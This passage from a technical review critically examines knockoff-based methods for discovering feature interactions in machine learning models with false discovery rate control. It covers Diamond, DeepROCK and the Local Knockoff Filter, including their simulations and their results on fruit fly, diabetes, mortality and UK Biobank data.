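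Chen and colleagues use the software pyGAM. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, pyGAM builds its curves from penalized B-splines (smooth curves joined from short polynomial pieces). With a penalty, the regression may remove less than the full single-feature effect, depending on the penalty's strength and how the analyst enters the terms. The curves would have a clearer role if the regression used a separate row for each sample, since eᵢ would then take many values.

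### The weights

Chen and colleagues want the regression to give more weight to pairs whose features are important, because they expect real interactions there. They estimate each weight with a logistic regression that predicts from the two importance scores whether a pair is original or contains a knockoff. They do not specify in the preprint which of the two probabilities becomes the weight, but it is presumably that of the pair's actual type.

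In the example, 200 of the 500 pairs with one relevant feature are original pairs, so those 200 have a weight of 0.4 and the other 300 have a weight of 0.6. Pairs of two relevant features are always original pairs and have a weight of 1. With these weights, the distilled score of the false pairs in the third row falls from 0.46 to 0.37, but the score of the real interactions falls by the same factor, from 0.72 to 0.57. A regression fits heavily weighted points more closely, so giving potential interactions more weight subtracts more of their scores.

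Weighting by such probabilities normally uses their inverse, which makes two groups more comparable. Diamond's formula multiplies by the probability itself.

The weights also disturb the symmetry between features and knockoffs. Swapping an irrelevant feature with its knockoff changes which pairs count as original, and therefore their weights, so the swap does more than exchange the distilled scores. The counting rule needs this symmetry even for pairs that contain an irrelevant feature. The effect is tiny in the example, where a pair of two irrelevant features has a distilled score of 0.0176 and a double-knockoff pair with the same reported score has 0.0186. The difference makes the method slightly more cautious here, but nothing ensures that it always will. Weights that ignored a pair's type would avoid the problem.

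### Seven models

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond with seven models. The settings below are for 30 features.

| Model | Main settings | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, a standard network | four hidden layers, the first with 60 units | second derivatives |
| FT-Transformer, an attention network for tables | 6 layers, 8 attention heads | second derivatives |
| Convolutional network | two convolutional layers | second derivatives |
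| Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection | one hidden layer of 15 units | second derivatives |
| XGBoost | software defaults | SHAP |
| LightGBM | software defaults | SHAP |
| Factorization machine | software defaults | learned coefficients |

The first three include DeepPINK's pairwise-coupling layer. Chen and colleagues describe no such layer for the others, so each knockoff presumably enters as a separate input.

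Each kind of model can produce spurious interactions in its own way. If a decision tree splits on X₁ and then splits only one branch on X₂, the effect of X₂ in the tree depends on X₁, even when the true effects are additive. In boosting, later trees correct much of this, but usually not all of it.

A factorization machine predicts the response from linear terms and products:

prediction = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ.

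The model learns a short vector vᵢ for each feature, and the coefficient of the product of two features is the inner product of their vectors. Diamond uses this coefficient as the interaction score. A feature with one strong interaction has a long vector, and because the same vector is used in all of that feature's pairs, its coefficients with other features can be sizable too.

For the four networks, the score is the Expected Hessian, a version of Integrated Hessians that draws the baselines and the points along the path at random. The printed formula has the cancellation problem described for DeepROCK. The printed single-feature formula also includes an extra factor α and gives zero importance to a feature with a purely linear effect. Taken literally, the formulas would miss a simple product of independent features, so the software may combine the values differently.

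Chen and colleagues deliberately included the convolutional network to see what happens when the model does not suit the data. Convolutions look for patterns among neighboring inputs, as in an image, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. The network also uses ReLU units. Unless the software replaces these with smooth ones before computing the second derivatives, as Janizek and colleagues recommend, every interaction score is zero and the method selects no pairs, which trivially keeps the FDR below the target. The preprint's description of the network does not mention such a replacement.

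### Simulations with and without distillation

The simulations use the same ten test functions, sample size and target FDR (q = 0.2) as DeepROCK's. Chen and colleagues again repeated each experiment 20 times, with new data, new knockoffs and a newly trained model each time.

Diamond controlled the FDR for all the models when it used distillation, but the counting rule failed to control it without distillation. This failure shows that spurious scores are a general problem and that the functions are hard enough to reveal it. Diamond's success shows that the spurious scores were close enough to additive, or the real interactions strong enough, for the counting rule to work with distillation.

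For single features, a model that fits badly reduces power but does not raise the FDR. This is not true for pairs, because a model of the wrong form may represent additive effects as interactions. Suppose the response is x₁² + x₂² plus noise and the model contains only linear terms and the product x₁x₂. If the features are strongly correlated, the product helps to predict the response beyond the linear terms, so the model will use it. The product does not help if the features are independent, so FDR control across seven models with independent features is weaker evidence than it seems.

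The number of repetitions also limits precision. If the false discovery proportion varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for its average extends about 0.05 in each direction.

To explain why distillation helps, Chen and colleagues compared the scores of original pairs with those of pairs that contain a knockoff, using the function F₁. Before distillation, the distributions clearly differed, which they interpret as a violation of the assumption behind the knockoff filter. After distillation, the distributions were closer.

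But these distributions should differ even when the counting rule works. F₁ has nine relevant features, so 225 of the 435 original pairs (52%) contain at least one of them. Only 261 of the 1,305 pairs with a knockoff (20%) do. If pairs with a relevant feature tend to score higher, original pairs score higher as a group, and the counting rule allows for this by subtracting the double-knockoff pairs. The comparison is also a poor test of the pairs that cause the trouble, those that join relevant features that do not interact. They make up only 25 of the 435 original pairs (about 6%), so they could all score too high without visibly shifting the curve. A more direct check would compare the scores of these 25 pairs with those of their own mixed and double-knockoff versions.

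### Three alternatives

Chen and colleagues compared Diamond with three other procedures, none of which controlled the FDR. Two of them start from p-values produced by the permutation procedure in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2022). The network in that paper summarizes each gene's variants in a hidden node, and Shapley scores between the nodes measure how strongly two genes interact.

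The first alternative applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values. The second applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m hypotheses. For 435 pairs, this sum is about 6.65, so at q = 0.2 the limit for the 20th smallest p-value falls from 0.0092 to 0.0014.

Benjamini-Yekutieli controls the FDR under any dependence among the p-values, as long as each p-value is valid. Its failure therefore suggests that some p-values are invalid. Dependence between pairs that share a feature could explain why Benjamini-Hochberg fails, but not why Benjamini-Yekutieli does.

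Valid permutation p-values are hard to construct for interactions because shuffling the response also removes the main effects. A network trained on the shuffled data has no main effects to misrepresent, so it does not show how high two features can score by chance when each affects the response but they do not interact. This makes the p-values for such pairs too small. A valid permutation must remove only the interactions, which requires a good model of the main effects. This may be what went wrong here, although the comparison does not identify the cause. Cui and colleagues also designed their procedure for genes, each represented by many variants, so the simulations use it outside its original setting.

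The third alternative gives each pair the larger of its two features' FDRs, as estimated with DeepPINK, so it treats every pair of relevant features as an interaction. We can calculate the resulting false discovery proportion for each of the ten test functions from its number of relevant features and true pairs. Even if the procedure identified the relevant features perfectly, the proportion would range from 0.67 (for F₉) to 0.82 (for F₅).

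The three failures show that the problem is difficult, but the comparison leaves out stronger competitors such as DeepROCK's calibration and a regression on main effects and products. The regression would show how much the machine learning models add.

### Robustness to the choice of knockoffs

The main simulations use the lasso-based knockoff generator of Blain and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also tried KnockoffGAN, Deep Knockoffs and a generator based on autoencoders. They conclude that Diamond controls the FDR with different knockoff designs.

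Chen and colleagues then tested bad knockoffs, which they made by shuffling each column separately. They describe these as invalid because shuffling violates the definition of model-X knockoffs. That is correct for correlated features, but they drew all features from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the preprint mentions no correlation between them.

If the features are independent, shuffled columns are valid knockoffs. The original column and its shuffled copy contain the same values in two equally likely orders, and neither is related to any other feature, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged. The shuffle also doesn't use the response, so the second property of knockoffs holds too. Diamond's good performance in this test is therefore expected with correct knockoffs, and is almost no evidence of how it would perform with incorrect ones.

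The comparison of generators has a similar limitation. Because the features are independent, a generator has no correlations to reproduce and only has to match a uniform distribution without copying the original values. A generator can fail at either task, so the comparison is of some use, but it doesn't test strong correlation, which is the main difficulty with real data.

A meaningful test needs correlated features. Barber and Candès found that shuffled columns failed as controls for single features even at a correlation of 0.3. The problem is at least as serious for pairs, because a false pair can pick up part of a true interaction's effect when one of its features is correlated with a feature in the true pair. Shuffling breaks that correlation, so a pair containing the shuffled copy can't pick up the same effect.

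For the multilayer perceptron, Chen and colleagues also tried Integrated Hessians and the weight-based score in place of the Expected Hessian, and they report that Diamond remained reliable. The weight-based score is a harder test of an additive correction than the choice of knockoffs is. The result suggests that the spurious scores in these ten functions were small compared with the scores of the real interactions.

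### The claim of guaranteed control

The preprint says Diamond guarantees FDR control, and its authors make the same claim elsewhere. In Ecosyste.ms' *Error-controlled interaction discovery in machine learning models*, the description of the released code calls the control "rigorous". In the talk slides, Lu calls the method a pioneering demonstration that interpreting machine learning models can achieve "statistical guarantees".

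No theorem supports this for pairs, even with distillation. For relevant features that don't interact, the accuracy of the counting rule now depends on how well the regression fits, and the problem of choosing the threshold from the same data remains. Chen and colleagues did show that Diamond controlled the FDR in their simulations.

Sawaya's theorem for single features does not fill the gap, because it requires a fully connected first layer and the pairwise-coupling layer is not fully connected. The theorem does cover attention, convolutions and dropout, so it applies to networks similar to some of those in the Diamond simulations.

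The article from the University of Wisconsin-Madison overstates what control of the false discovery rate (FDR) provides. It describes the FDR as an estimate of the odds that a given interaction is wrong, but the FDR is the expected proportion of false interactions in a whole list. Lu explains in the article that biologists can often afford to test only about ten interactions, and asks how to make sure that these are "guaranteed to be the 10 most likely to trigger the disease". Even exact FDR control would not ensure that. At q = 0.2, it would allow an average of two false pairs in lists of ten, and control over a longer list would not apply to its top ten.

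### Limits that the paper concedes

Chen and colleagues observe that Diamond tends to be conservative, selecting fewer pairs than the FDR target would allow. They suggest refining the FDR estimate to gain power. The pairwise-coupling layer also increases power, but it works only in neural networks, and they know of no equivalent for other models. They note that Diamond cannot separate direct interactions from indirect ones that arise through a third feature.

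Finally, Diamond finds only interactions between pairs of features. Chen and colleagues consider larger groups important for understanding diseases and drug effects, but the number of candidates grows quickly with group size. With 30 features, there are 4,060 original triples and another 28,420 that replace at least one feature with its knockoff.

The counting rule itself extends to triples easily. Each triple has eight versions, depending on which of its features the analyst replaces with knockoffs. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the numbers of triples above the threshold with exactly one, two and three knockoffs. The estimated number of false original triples is then

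T₁ − T₂ + T₃.

A triple has eight versions, because each of its three features can be either the original or its knockoff. If one feature is irrelevant, swapping it with its knockoff groups the versions into four couples, and the two versions in each couple are equally likely to exceed the threshold. They differ by one knockoff, so they have opposite signs in the alternating sum over all eight versions, and the sum is zero on average. The seven versions with knockoffs, combined with the appropriate signs, therefore give the right expected count for the original triple. As with pairs, this requires exchangeable knockoffs, symmetric scoring and a fixed threshold, and it does not cover three relevant features that do not interact. Distillation would also need to remove pairwise interactions, because a triple can score high when only two of its features interact.

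## Results on fruit fly, diabetes and mortality data

Chen and colleagues applied DeepROCK to two real datasets, on fruit fly DNA and on mortality, and applied Diamond to both of these and to a diabetes dataset. Unlike the simulated features, real features are usually correlated, and nobody has a complete list of their true interactions. Nobody can measure the FDR without such a list, so both papers instead check how many of the selected pairs have support in earlier research. A University of Wisconsin-Madison article says that the team "validated" Diamond on these data, but this did not include measuring the FDR.

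### DeepROCK on fruit fly enhancers

Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene when proteins called transcription factors bind to them. The fly dataset comes from *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017). It covers 7,809 DNA sequences that biologists inserted into fly embryos to see whether they switched on a test gene. About 10% of the sequences switched it on. The 36 features measure how strongly 23 transcription factors and 13 histone modifications (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA) appear at each sequence.

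At q = 0.1, DeepROCK selected 17 pairs of transcription factors with one of its two scores and 14 with the other. Chen and colleagues first compared these pairs with a list of known interactions from Basu and colleagues, then looked up the pairs not on the list in a database.

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs | 17 | 14 |
| On the list of known interactions | 9 | 7 |
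| Only in the database | 3 | 4 |
| In neither | 5 (29%) | 3 (21%) |

The shares of pairs without support are two to three times the target, but they are not estimates of the false discovery proportion, because a true pair may be missing from both sources and a false pair may appear in one by chance.

The sources support 12 of the 17 selected pairs. This is the expected count if all 17 are true and the sources contain 71% of all true interactions and no false ones. It is also the expected count if about 8 of the 17 are false and the sources contain 90% of the true interactions and half of the false pairs.

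### The list of known interactions

The list depends on the same fly data. Basu and colleagues developed iRF, an algorithm that trains random forests and looks for features that often appear together on the paths through the trees. It found 20 stable pairs of transcription factors in these sequences, and the list consists of the 16 for which they found support in the literature. A true interaction that iRF missed can't be on the list, and DeepROCK's overlap with it partly reflects agreement between two algorithms on the same data.

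The literature search also used a different meaning of "interaction". A pair counted if one factor regulates the other, or if earlier work had linked joint binding of the two to higher activity of other genes. Neither criterion requires a non-additive effect on enhancers. Basu and colleagues note that iRF does not distinguish additive from non-additive effects.

The 23 transcription factors form 253 pairs, so 17 pairs chosen at random would include about one of the 16 on the list, far fewer than DeepROCK's 9. But the 16 pairs involve only seven factors, which form 21 pairs. If a method identified these seven as important and then paired them at random, on average 76% of its pairs would be on the list, even though it hadn't detected any interactions. The overlap is therefore good evidence that DeepROCK finds important factors, but weak evidence that it finds interactions.

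The database, TFLink, combines ten older databases and includes results from large-scale experiments. It records which genes each transcription factor regulates, so an entry for two factors again doesn't show a non-additive effect. Neither paper reports how many of the 253 pairs have an entry. If 40% do, we would expect about 3 of 8 randomly chosen pairs to be in the database, as many as Chen and colleagues found among the 8 pairs missing from the list.

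### Diamond's top five fly pairs

To apply Diamond, Chen and colleagues trained six kinds of model on the fruit fly data and repeated each analysis 20 times with new knockoffs and random seeds. They ranked the pairs by the lowest target FDR at which Diamond would select them, then compared the top five with the same list.

| Method | Top-five pairs on the list |
|---|---|
| Diamond with FT-Transformer | 5 |
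| Diamond with factorization machine | 4 |
| Diamond with multilayer perceptron | 3 |
| Diamond with LightGBM | 3 |
| Diamond with XGBoost | 3 |
| Permutation p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg | 0 |
| Permutation p-values with Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0 |

The sixth model, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, gave all pairs except one the same FDR level, so it had no meaningful top five.

Diamond clearly matches the list better than the permutation methods. But about four in five random pairs of the seven factors would also match, so these results have the same weakness as DeepROCK's. They also test only the top of the ranking and don't show whether the FDR stays below a target.

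All five of the multilayer perceptron's top pairs contain the factor Twist. Its partners are Zelda, Bicoid, Krüppel, Snail and Zeste, and its pairs with the first three are on the list. Twist may really interact with many factors, or distillation may not have fully removed its individual effect. These matches don't show which explanation is right, because the list pairs Twist with 6 of the 22 other factors, so five partners chosen at random would produce at least three matches about 10% of the time.

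Chen and colleagues cite more specific evidence for the interaction between Snail and Twist. The two factors bind to very similar DNA sequences, and one can't bind where the other already has. In the fitted network, a high level of Twist also reduced Snail's contribution to the prediction. Competition for binding sites is a plausible mechanism for a non-additive effect, so it is better evidence for the interaction than a database entry would be.

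### Indirect interactions

Chen and colleagues explain the remaining fly pairs as transitive, or indirect, interactions. If factor 1 interacts strongly with factor 2, and factor 2 with factor 3, they expect factors 1 and 3 to score high also. For example, DeepROCK selected the pair Snail and Zelda with both of its scores, and each of these factors interacts with Twist.

In the Diamond paper, they write that indirect interactions still fit the definition of a non-additive interaction. Whether this is right depends on the situation:

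| Response (plus noise) | Measured features | Do X₁ and X₃ interact? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ | all three | no |
| X₁X₂, with X₃ correlated with X₂ | all three | no, because X₃ is irrelevant |
| X₁X₂, with X₃ correlated with X₂ | only X₁ and X₃ | yes, because X₃ stands in for X₂ |

In the first case, the effect of X₁ depends on X₂ but not on X₃, so a high score for the pair X₁ and X₃ is an error. The simulations in both papers treat such pairs as false. In the test function F₃, for example, x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, but x₁ and x₃ do not interact.

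Snail, Twist and Zelda are all features in the fly data, so an interaction between Snail and Zelda that exists only through Twist should count as false. If the same is true of all the unsupported pairs, the false discovery proportions are at least 0.29 and 0.21, well above the target of 0.1. The explanation therefore makes the results look worse, though proportions this high would not prove that DeepROCK fails to control the FDR, since the proportion in a single dataset can exceed its average.

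In the third case, the interaction is real for the measured features and can help predict the response, but an experiment that changes only X₃ would not reproduce it. A biologist would probably consider it a false lead even though it meets the statistical definition of a true interaction. Chen and colleagues suggest using causal inference to isolate direct interactions in future work.

Indirect explanations are also easy to find. On the list of known interactions, Twist and Zelda each interact with all of the other six factors, so any unlisted pair of the seven is linked indirectly. For Twist and Zeste, Chen and colleagues name six intermediates from another database. One of them, Raf, is an enzyme and not a transcription factor, so it is not among the model's features and a high score can't have arisen through it. If each factor were linked to a random 10% of 1,000 genes, two factors would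 share about ten intermediates on average, and almost every pair would share at least one.

### Mortality in the United States

The mortality dataset follows 14,407 people whom a US health survey examined between 1971 and 1974. By 1992, 4,785 of them had died. The two papers used different sets of features and counted different pairs:

| | DeepROCK | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 79 clinical and laboratory measurements | 35 measurements, with categories converted to yes/no features |
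| Pairs checked | all those selected at q = 0.1 | the ten highest-ranked |
| Pairs with literature support | 6 of 7 and 10 of 12, for its two scores | 3 of 10 |

The standard for literature support changed between the DeepROCK and Diamond papers, so Diamond's lower share doesn't show that it performed worse. When Chen and colleagues report DeepROCK's literature support, they use blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) and potassium as an example. They argue that urea nitrogen is associated with kidney disease, and that abnormal potassium raises mortality in people with kidney disease. In the Diamond paper, they give the same argument but list the pair among those without literature support and call it indirect.

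Some of the evidence does concern interactions. One study found that the link between a high sedimentation rate (a sign of inflammation) and mortality can differ by sex, which is directly an interaction between sedimentation rate and sex. Another found a U-shaped relation between mortality and the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine, which can imply an interaction. For example, if risk depends on the square of log(urea nitrogen) − log(creatinine), expanding the square gives a product of the two logarithms.

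Other evidence shows only that both features matter, or that they are related. Chen and colleagues link urea nitrogen to the sedimentation rate through creatinine, which is related to urea nitrogen and was studied alongside the sedimentation rate in patients with a rare kidney disease. Neither fact implies that the sedimentation rate changes the effect of urea nitrogen on mortality.

Chen and colleagues searched the literature after seeing the results, and they did not search for random pairs as a comparison. Common blood measurements are so widely studied that many random pairs would probably have some support too. If 30% of random pairs had support, the expected number in 10 would be 3, the same as Diamond's result. If 10% did, at least 3 of 10 random pairs would still have support about 7% of the time. In a better test, someone would search the literature for a mix of the selected pairs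 and others whose features are equally important individually, without knowing which pairs the method selected.

Diamond's yes/no features raise a separate problem if every category has its own column. Exactly one column in each group then equals 1, so the others determine any one column. As with product columns, the only valid knockoffs are exact copies, which are useless as controls. Leaving out one category from each group would avoid this.

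### Diabetes progression

The diabetes dataset is much smaller, with 442 patients and ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. The response measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Chen and colleagues applied Diamond to this dataset with the same six kinds of model they used for the fly data.

Three models identified an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides (fats in the blood). In the fitted multilayer perceptron, high triglycerides strengthened the effect of a high body mass index. The FT-Transformer instead identified interactions between blood pressure and high-density lipoproteins (a form of cholesterol) and between age and sex.

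Chen and colleagues cite three papers as evidence that high body mass index and high triglycerides increase the risk of diabetes. Judging by their titles, one is about the risk of developing diabetes, another is about osteoporosis in people with diabetes, and the third is about weight loss after stomach surgery. Even the first links the two features to developing the disease, not to their joint effect on its progression.

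The evidence for the FT-Transformer's pairs has similar gaps. One study links high-density lipoproteins to high blood pressure in certain people, which is a relation between two features, not a joint effect on the response. For age and sex, Chen and colleagues cite research showing that men tend to be diagnosed with diabetes at a younger age than women. This is closer to an interaction, but it again concerns the onset of diabetes.

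Chen and colleagues also report that all ten features help the multilayer perceptron predict progression. If all ten are truly relevant, every false pair joins two relevant features, and in that case even exact knockoffs do not guarantee that the counting rule is right. Diamond ranked most pairs of strong predictors low, which is encouraging because it suggests that distillation removed much of their individual effects. But this does not show whether the few pairs at the top are true interactions.

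### When models disagree

Diamond tests hypotheses about the data, so the true interactions are the same whichever model an analyst uses. When two models produce different lists, at least one has missed true interactions or selected false ones. Both could still control the FDR, for example if each has low power and finds different true interactions.

On the fly data, the factorization machine matched the list more often than the multilayer perceptron did, although Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models, such as transformers, find interactions better than weaker ones, such as factorization machines. With only five pairs per model, a difference of one pair means little.

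An analyst who combines the models' lists can lose error control, as with SLIDE's repeated runs, because each model may add different false pairs to the same true ones. Choosing the model whose results have the most support in the literature is also risky, because the literature is then used both to select the results and to check them.

Keeping only pairs that several models select would remove the false pairs that appear in just one list. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so three models selecting the pair of body mass index and triglycerides is weaker evidence than three independent studies finding it. The 20 repetitions have the same limitation because they vary the knockoffs and random seeds but reuse the same patients, whereas the FDR is an average over new data.

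### Checks that do not depend on the literature

To test whether Diamond still controls the FDR when features have realistic correlations, researchers could keep the real features and simulate a response with known interactions. They could then measure the FDR, at least for the simulated responses. Blain and colleagues did this for single features with brain scans, and Basu and colleagues tested iRF with simulations based on the fly data.

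Held-out data can provide evidence about individual pairs. *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* describes a method that, like K-Split, finds interactions in one part of the data and estimates their size in another.

Basu and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind on held-out sequences for three fly factors. When Krüppel binding was below its median, fewer than 10% of the sequences were active, whatever the levels of Giant and Zelda. When it was above the median and the other two factors also bound strongly, up to 60% were active. This is more direct evidence of a joint effect than a match with the literature, but whether the effect counts as an interaction still depends on the scale. Suppose 2% of sequences are active with neither of two factors and 10% with either one alone. If the effects add on the log-odds scale,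 which logistic regression uses, 38% will be active with both. That increase is much larger than the sum of the separate increases, even though there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

Researchers can also test whether interactions improve a model's predictions. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* did this for high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey. A boosted tree model in which each tree could use only one feature had an AUC of 0.8888 on held-out data, compared with 0.8898 for a model that allowed interactions. This small gap suggests that interactions add little to the prediction, though weak ones may still exist. The same comparison on the diabetes and mortality data would show how much interaction there is for Diamond to find.

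## The Local Knockoff Filter, which tests associations within subgroups

DeepROCK and Diamond have no proof of FDR control for pairs of features. *Searching for local associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Gablenz, Sesia and colleagues, 2024) proves FDR control for a narrower question, whether a feature is relevant within a subgroup of the population, such as women or people with a high body mass index. Its method, the Local Knockoff Filter, finds subgroups and tests them on the same data. The method builds on an earlier one from *Searching for subgroup-specific associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Sesia and Sun, 2023). The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the 2024 paper in April 2026.

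### Local hypotheses

The method separates the features the analyst wants to test from covariates, such as sex and age, that describe the context. A genetic study might have hundreds of thousands of genetic variants as features but only a few covariates.

For each feature, the covariates divide people into non-overlapping subgroups. The local hypothesis for a feature and a subgroup is that, for everyone in the subgroup, the response is independent of the feature given the other features and the covariates. The hypothesis is false if the feature matters for anyone in the subgroup.

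In an example from the paper, X₁ affects the response only in women, X₂ affects it only in overweight people, and X₃ has no effect. A test on the whole population can show that X₁ and X₂ are relevant, but not for whom. The local hypothesis for X₁ is false for women and true for men, and this difference defines an interaction between X₁ and sex without a regression model. The definition also does not depend on the scale of the response, because if X₁ gives no information about a man's response, it also gives none about the logarithm of that response.

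This definition is narrower than that of a non-additive interaction, as the table shows for four possible effects of X₁.

| Effect of one unit of X₁ in women | Effect in men | Non-additive interaction with sex? | X₁ is relevant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | women only |
| 2 | 1 | yes | both |
| 1 | −1 | yes | both |
| 1 | 1 | no | both |

Only the first row is an interaction in the local sense. The interaction in the second row can disappear on another scale, such as a logarithmic one. No increasing transformation removes the interaction in the third row, yet the local hypotheses can't distinguish it from the fourth. (The paper calls both hypotheses "true" in a case like the second row, but this is a slip, since X₁ matters in both groups.)

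### Earlier tests for regions and environments

Running the ordinary knockoff filter separately on each known subgroup leaves less data for each model, as Gimenez and Zou (2019) point out in *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*. They use the whole dataset to model the features' distribution and test whether a feature matters within a region, while controlling a local version of the FDR. Their regions depend on the values of both features and knockoffs, which Gablenz and colleagues say can make the results hard to interpret.

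Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning in Genome-Wide Association Studies with Knockoffs*, study data from several environments, such as populations with different ancestry. Pooling the data can show that a feature matters in at least one environment, but not that it matters in the one of interest. They therefore take the sign of each W from the target population and let the other populations influence only its size. For example, if W is 10 in the other populations, equal weights turn a W of 2 in the target population into 6, and a W of −2 into −6. The signs of irrelevant features remain coin flips, so the filter still controls the FDR if the analyst sets the weights in advance.

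This approach also fixes the environments in advance and uses the same ones for every feature. The Local Knockoff Filter can instead divide people by sex for one feature and by age for another, and it can learn these divisions from the data.

### Hiding the identity of the knockoffs

The adaptive version of the filter has five steps:

1. Generate knockoffs that are exchangeable with the features given the covariates.
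2. For each person and each feature, toss a fair coin, and swap the feature's value with its knockoff's value if it lands heads. The result is the cloaked dataset.
3. Use any algorithm to find promising subgroups for each feature, giving it only the cloaked dataset.
4. For each feature and subgroup, reveal which values are original, fit a model, and compute W as the feature's importance minus its knockoff's.
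5. Apply the usual threshold, with the added 1, to all the W's together.

Suppose a woman has a value of 1.8 for X₁ and 0.6 for its knockoff. The cloaked dataset contains both values, her response and her covariates, but doesn't identify which value is the original. Without using the response, the best guess for X₁ is the average, 1.2. If the knockoff is independent of the feature, these averages keep half the feature's variance. For a weak effect, searching the cloaked data is therefore about as informative as searching half the sample with the true values.

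Data splitting similarly weakens the search, but it also leaves only half the people for the tests. Cloaking lets the tests use everyone in a subgroup.

To find subgroups, Gablenz and colleagues fit a lasso to the cloaked columns, the covariates and the products of the two. For each feature, they keep the one or two covariates with the strongest products. Two yes/no covariates give four subgroups. If the lasso selects no products for a feature, that feature's only subgroup is the whole sample. More covariates can give more precise subgroups but leave fewer people in each.

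In step 4, the model for X₁ in women uses the true values of X₁ and its knockoff for women only. All other features stay cloaked, which makes it harder to account for their effects. Using the cloaked data from everyone to set the penalty on each feature can recover some power.

### Why the signs are still coin flips

If X₁ is irrelevant for all men, then by exchangeability, swapping it with its knockoff for every man in the dataset does not change the joint distribution of features, knockoffs, covariates and response. The swap also can't be detected from the cloaked dataset, because a fair coin flip determined the order of each pair of values. Given the cloaked dataset, the data with and without this swap are therefore equally likely.

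The subgroups depend only on the cloaked dataset, so they are the same with or without the swap. The swap reverses the sign of W for X₁ in men. It changes no other W, because the models for other features, and for X₁ in women, use only cloaked values of X₁ for men. The signs for all true local hypotheses are therefore independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the proof for the ordinary filter applies.

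Under the theorem, the FDR is at most q, given the subgroups the search chose. The theorem requires independent observations, exact knockoffs given the covariates, subgroups chosen only from the cloaked data, and scores with the symmetry just described. The response can depend on the features in any way, and this relation can differ from person to person.

If the analyst searched the original data instead, the search could favor subgroups in which an irrelevant feature happens to predict the response better than its knockoff. W would then be positive more than half the time.

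The method avoids the two obstacles to a proof for feature pairs. It never swaps the covariates, so it doesn't matter whether they are relevant. Each hypothesis also has its own block of values to swap, whereas swapping one irrelevant feature changes the scores of many feature pairs. But the theorem limits false statements that X₁ matters in women, not false statements that X₁ interacts with sex. If X₁ has the same effect in both sexes, selecting it in each counts as two correct discoveries.

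### Simulations

In the first simulation, Gablenz and colleagues generated 300 to 10,000 observations of 20 features and 80 covariates. Ten features had an effect, each only in observations where two randomly chosen covariates both equaled 1, usually about a quarter of the sample. The target was q = 0.1, and they averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

Both the adaptive local filter and the ordinary (global) filter controlled the FDR. The global filter detected relevant features well, but its discoveries always referred to the whole sample, even though the feature did not affect most of it. With more data, the local filter increasingly identified the right subgroups. Data splitting also controlled the FDR but had less power. Searching and testing on the same uncloaked data produced too many false discoveries.

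Power here means the share of relevant features that the method selects in at least one subgroup containing people they affect. A method can therefore have full power even if its subgroups are too broad, so the paper also reports the share of people in each selected subgroup whom the feature affects.

The second simulation used real genotypes from 4,420 people, with 8,832 variants from chromosome 21 and a simulated response. One percent of the variants affected the response, half of them in everyone and half only in people with one value of a yes/no covariate. A second covariate had no influence.

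The adaptive local filter had the highest overall power of the methods that controlled the FDR. It matched the global filter at finding effects in the whole population and was much better at finding effects in one subgroup. It also had more power than data splitting and than a local filter that always used the four subgroups formed by the two covariates. But when nearly all effects were the same for everyone, the global filter had the highest power, because dividing the sample has no benefit then.

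A third experiment used data from a trial of five ways to encourage blood donation among 80,000 people. Only 797 donated, too few for useful local tests, so Gablenz and colleagues simulated the responses. The local filter again controlled the FDR and had more power than data splitting. The comparison with the global filter is harder to interpret because the paper reports that the global filter made discoveries. With the added 1 and q = 0.1, it would have to select at least ten features, and there are only five. This experiment may have used a different threshold or target.

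### Waist-hip ratio in women and men

Gablenz and colleagues applied the method to the waist-hip ratio (waist circumference divided by hip circumference). They used 591,513 genetic variants from 346,119 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Sex was the only covariate that could define subgroups. It is independent of the variants on the non-sex chromosomes, which makes it easier to construct suitable knockoffs.

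Neighboring variants are strongly correlated, so the analysis tested groups of variants, with a median width of 81,000 DNA letters. The search on the cloaked data produced 15,001 hypotheses about the whole sample and 175 about each sex. At q = 0.1, the methods made the following numbers of discoveries:

| Method | Whole sample | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive local filter | 484 | 46 | 11 | 541 |
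| Global filter | 595 | – | – | 595 |
| Local filter, always divided by sex | – | 257 | 82 | 339 |
| Global filter, run separately for each sex | – | 271 | 63 | 334 |

The adaptive filter made 57 discoveries for one sex or the other, including 20 that the global filter missed. Earlier studies had reported sex differences for 28 of the 57. Another 26 were in regions known to be linked to waist-hip ratio, or to that ratio adjusted for body mass index, but with no known sex difference. The other three had only weak earlier evidence. This is better support than the literature checks provided for DeepROCK and Diamond, because the 28 matches concern a difference in effect and not just the importance of two features.

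The FDR guarantee covers all 541 discoveries together, not the 57 on their own. If 54 of the 541 are false, the false discovery proportion is just below 0.1, even if all 54 are among the 57. The earlier evidence makes that unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out. An analyst could get a separate guarantee by applying the threshold only to the 350 hypotheses about one sex, which would be valid because the cloaked data alone determine which hypotheses those are.

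The results also come from a single set of knockoffs. A new set, or new coin tosses for the cloaking, could give a somewhat different list.

### Discoveries in one subgroup and differences between subgroups

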